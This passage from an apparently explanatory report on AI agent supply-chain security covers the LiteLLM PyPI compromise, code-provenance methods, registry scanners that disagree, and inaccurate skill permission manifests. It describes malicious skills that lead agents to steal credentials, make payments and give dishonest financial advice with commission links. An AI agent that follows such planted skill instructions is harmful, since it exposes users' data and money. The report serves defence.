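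These skills could use everything the agent could, including its files, command shell and logged-in accounts. The data-stealing skills could have taken much less from a sandbox without saved credentials. The payment skill needed a different control, such as a wallet that requires approval for each new recipient. Access control could block the connection that supplied the commission links, but it cannot detect dishonest financial advice.

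### A compromised AI library

LiteLLM is a Python library and gateway that connects programs to models from many companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, where they were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch, which first reported the compromise to PyPI, describes it in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, and sent what it found to the attackers.

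*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's founders Dholakia and Jaff (2026), traces the attack to a security scanner called Trivy. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without fixing its version, in the same environment as the long-lived credentials for publishing releases. When attackers compromised Trivy, they could read those credentials. The scanner needed only to read the code, but it also had the authority to publish LiteLLM. Separate environments for scanning and publishing would have narrowed that authority, and LiteLLM is now introducing them along with short-lived credentials.

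A developer could also receive the malicious code without choosing LiteLLM, because some agent frameworks and MCP servers depend on it. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image pinned the version of every dependency.

### Proof of origin

Suppliers and customers can use several methods to establish what a piece of code is and where it came from:

| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
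|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | Every installation uses the version the developer chose | Whether that version is safe |
| Signing | The holder of a particular key approved the file | Whether that person is honest |
| Build provenance | Which source code and build system produced the file | Whether the source code is harmful |
| Component list | Which packages and versions a program contains | What each package does |

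SLSA is a framework for grading how well a supplier protects its build process and its records of each build. Sigstore is a set of tools for signing software and recording the signatures in a public log. LiteLLM now signs its container images with Cosign, one of the Sigstore tools.

Such records help only if somebody checks them. The malicious Nx packages lacked the project's usual provenance record, so the maintainers could tell that the packages had not come from its build pipeline. But npm installed them because it did not require the record. A component list would have helped companies find the malicious LiteLLM versions quickly, but only after someone had discovered that those versions were malicious.

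None of these methods limits what the code may do. The author of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16 and provided an accurate record of how it was built, and the package would still have had permission to send and copy users' email.

Version pinning and code verification are hard to apply to skills and hosted servers. Pandey and colleagues found that of 2,871 skill listings with dependencies, 99 percent left at least one dependency's version unpinned. A company that uses a hosted MCP server never receives the server's code, so the company has nothing to pin or verify. Keeping a list of such servers can also be difficult. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), 193 of the 464 servers confirmed in one scan of the internet were missing from another scan three days later.

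### Registry review

Registries can screen add-ons before users install them, but different scanners often flag different add-ons as dangerous. Koc and colleagues, some of whom work for the foundation behind OpenClaw, compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. For any two scanners, both flagged at most 10.4 percent of the skills that either one flagged. This is partly because the scanners check for different things. One combines the results of many antivirus programs, while another examines whether a skill's instructions give the agent too much freedom.

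In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had two people review 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the three scanners' results. In weighted estimates, the best scanner caught 61 percent of the skills that the reviewers flagged, and the worst caught 22 percent. The reviewers also flagged about 24 percent of the skills that all three scanners had passed. A flag meant that a skill needed a closer look, not that it was malicious. The sample came from only 276 skills with complete records, so the estimates may not hold for the whole registry, but they are a good reason not to treat a "clean" badge as permission to run a skill.

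A harmless skill may also do something that a particular company forbids. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) reports 705 skills that passed every scanner and the registry's own review, but whose instructions included an action that many organizations prohibit. Even if a registry screens for malice, each company still has to decide what its agents may do.

### Permission manifests

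A permission manifest lists what an add-on needs to access, as in an Android app. The standard format for skills has an optional field for listing tools, but this field does not restrict access. In at least one major agent, listing a tool turns off its confirmation prompts, and all unlisted tools remain available.

Pandey and colleagues compared these declarations with the contents of skills from two marketplaces. Only 770 of the 6,061 listings with readable headers declared any tools. The declarations were often inaccurate:

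| Declaration | Listings | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches what the skill can do | 166 | 22% |
| Only leaves something out | 300 | 39% |
| Only lists something unnecessary | 147 | 19% |
| Does both | 157 | 20% |

Listing an unnecessary tool can do more harm than leaving out a necessary one, because it removes a permission prompt that might have stopped a bad action. The skill format has no way to declare access to credentials, though 13 percent of the skills in the study appeared to use them.

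These figures come from a scanner that belongs to the company where most of the researchers work, and it uses language models to infer what a skill can do. Xiong and Zhang used simpler text rules and found signs of privileged actions in 85 percent of the ClawHub skills they could read. Their rules treat a web address as evidence of network access, so the 85 percent figure is probably too high. But both studies found that skill authors rarely declare permissions. In Xiong and Zhang's data, only 450 of 153,986 signs of privileged access came from declared fields.

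*SkillGuard* (2026) proposes a manifest for each skill, which software would enforce while the skill runs. Each entry would name a type of action and could add limits, such as allowing file access only within the current workspace. The supplier's manifest would still be only a request, and the user's policy would have to determine how much of it to grant.

Even an honest author may struggle to write an accurate manifest, because the model decides how to carry out the skill's instructions. Taneja and Weber recorded 144 commands that an agent ran while following 39 skills. Only two appeared word for word in the skills' documentation, and about 35 percent had a type of effect not found in any of the documentation's code examples. A manifest based on those examples would have blocked that 35 percent, whether or not the user's task required them.
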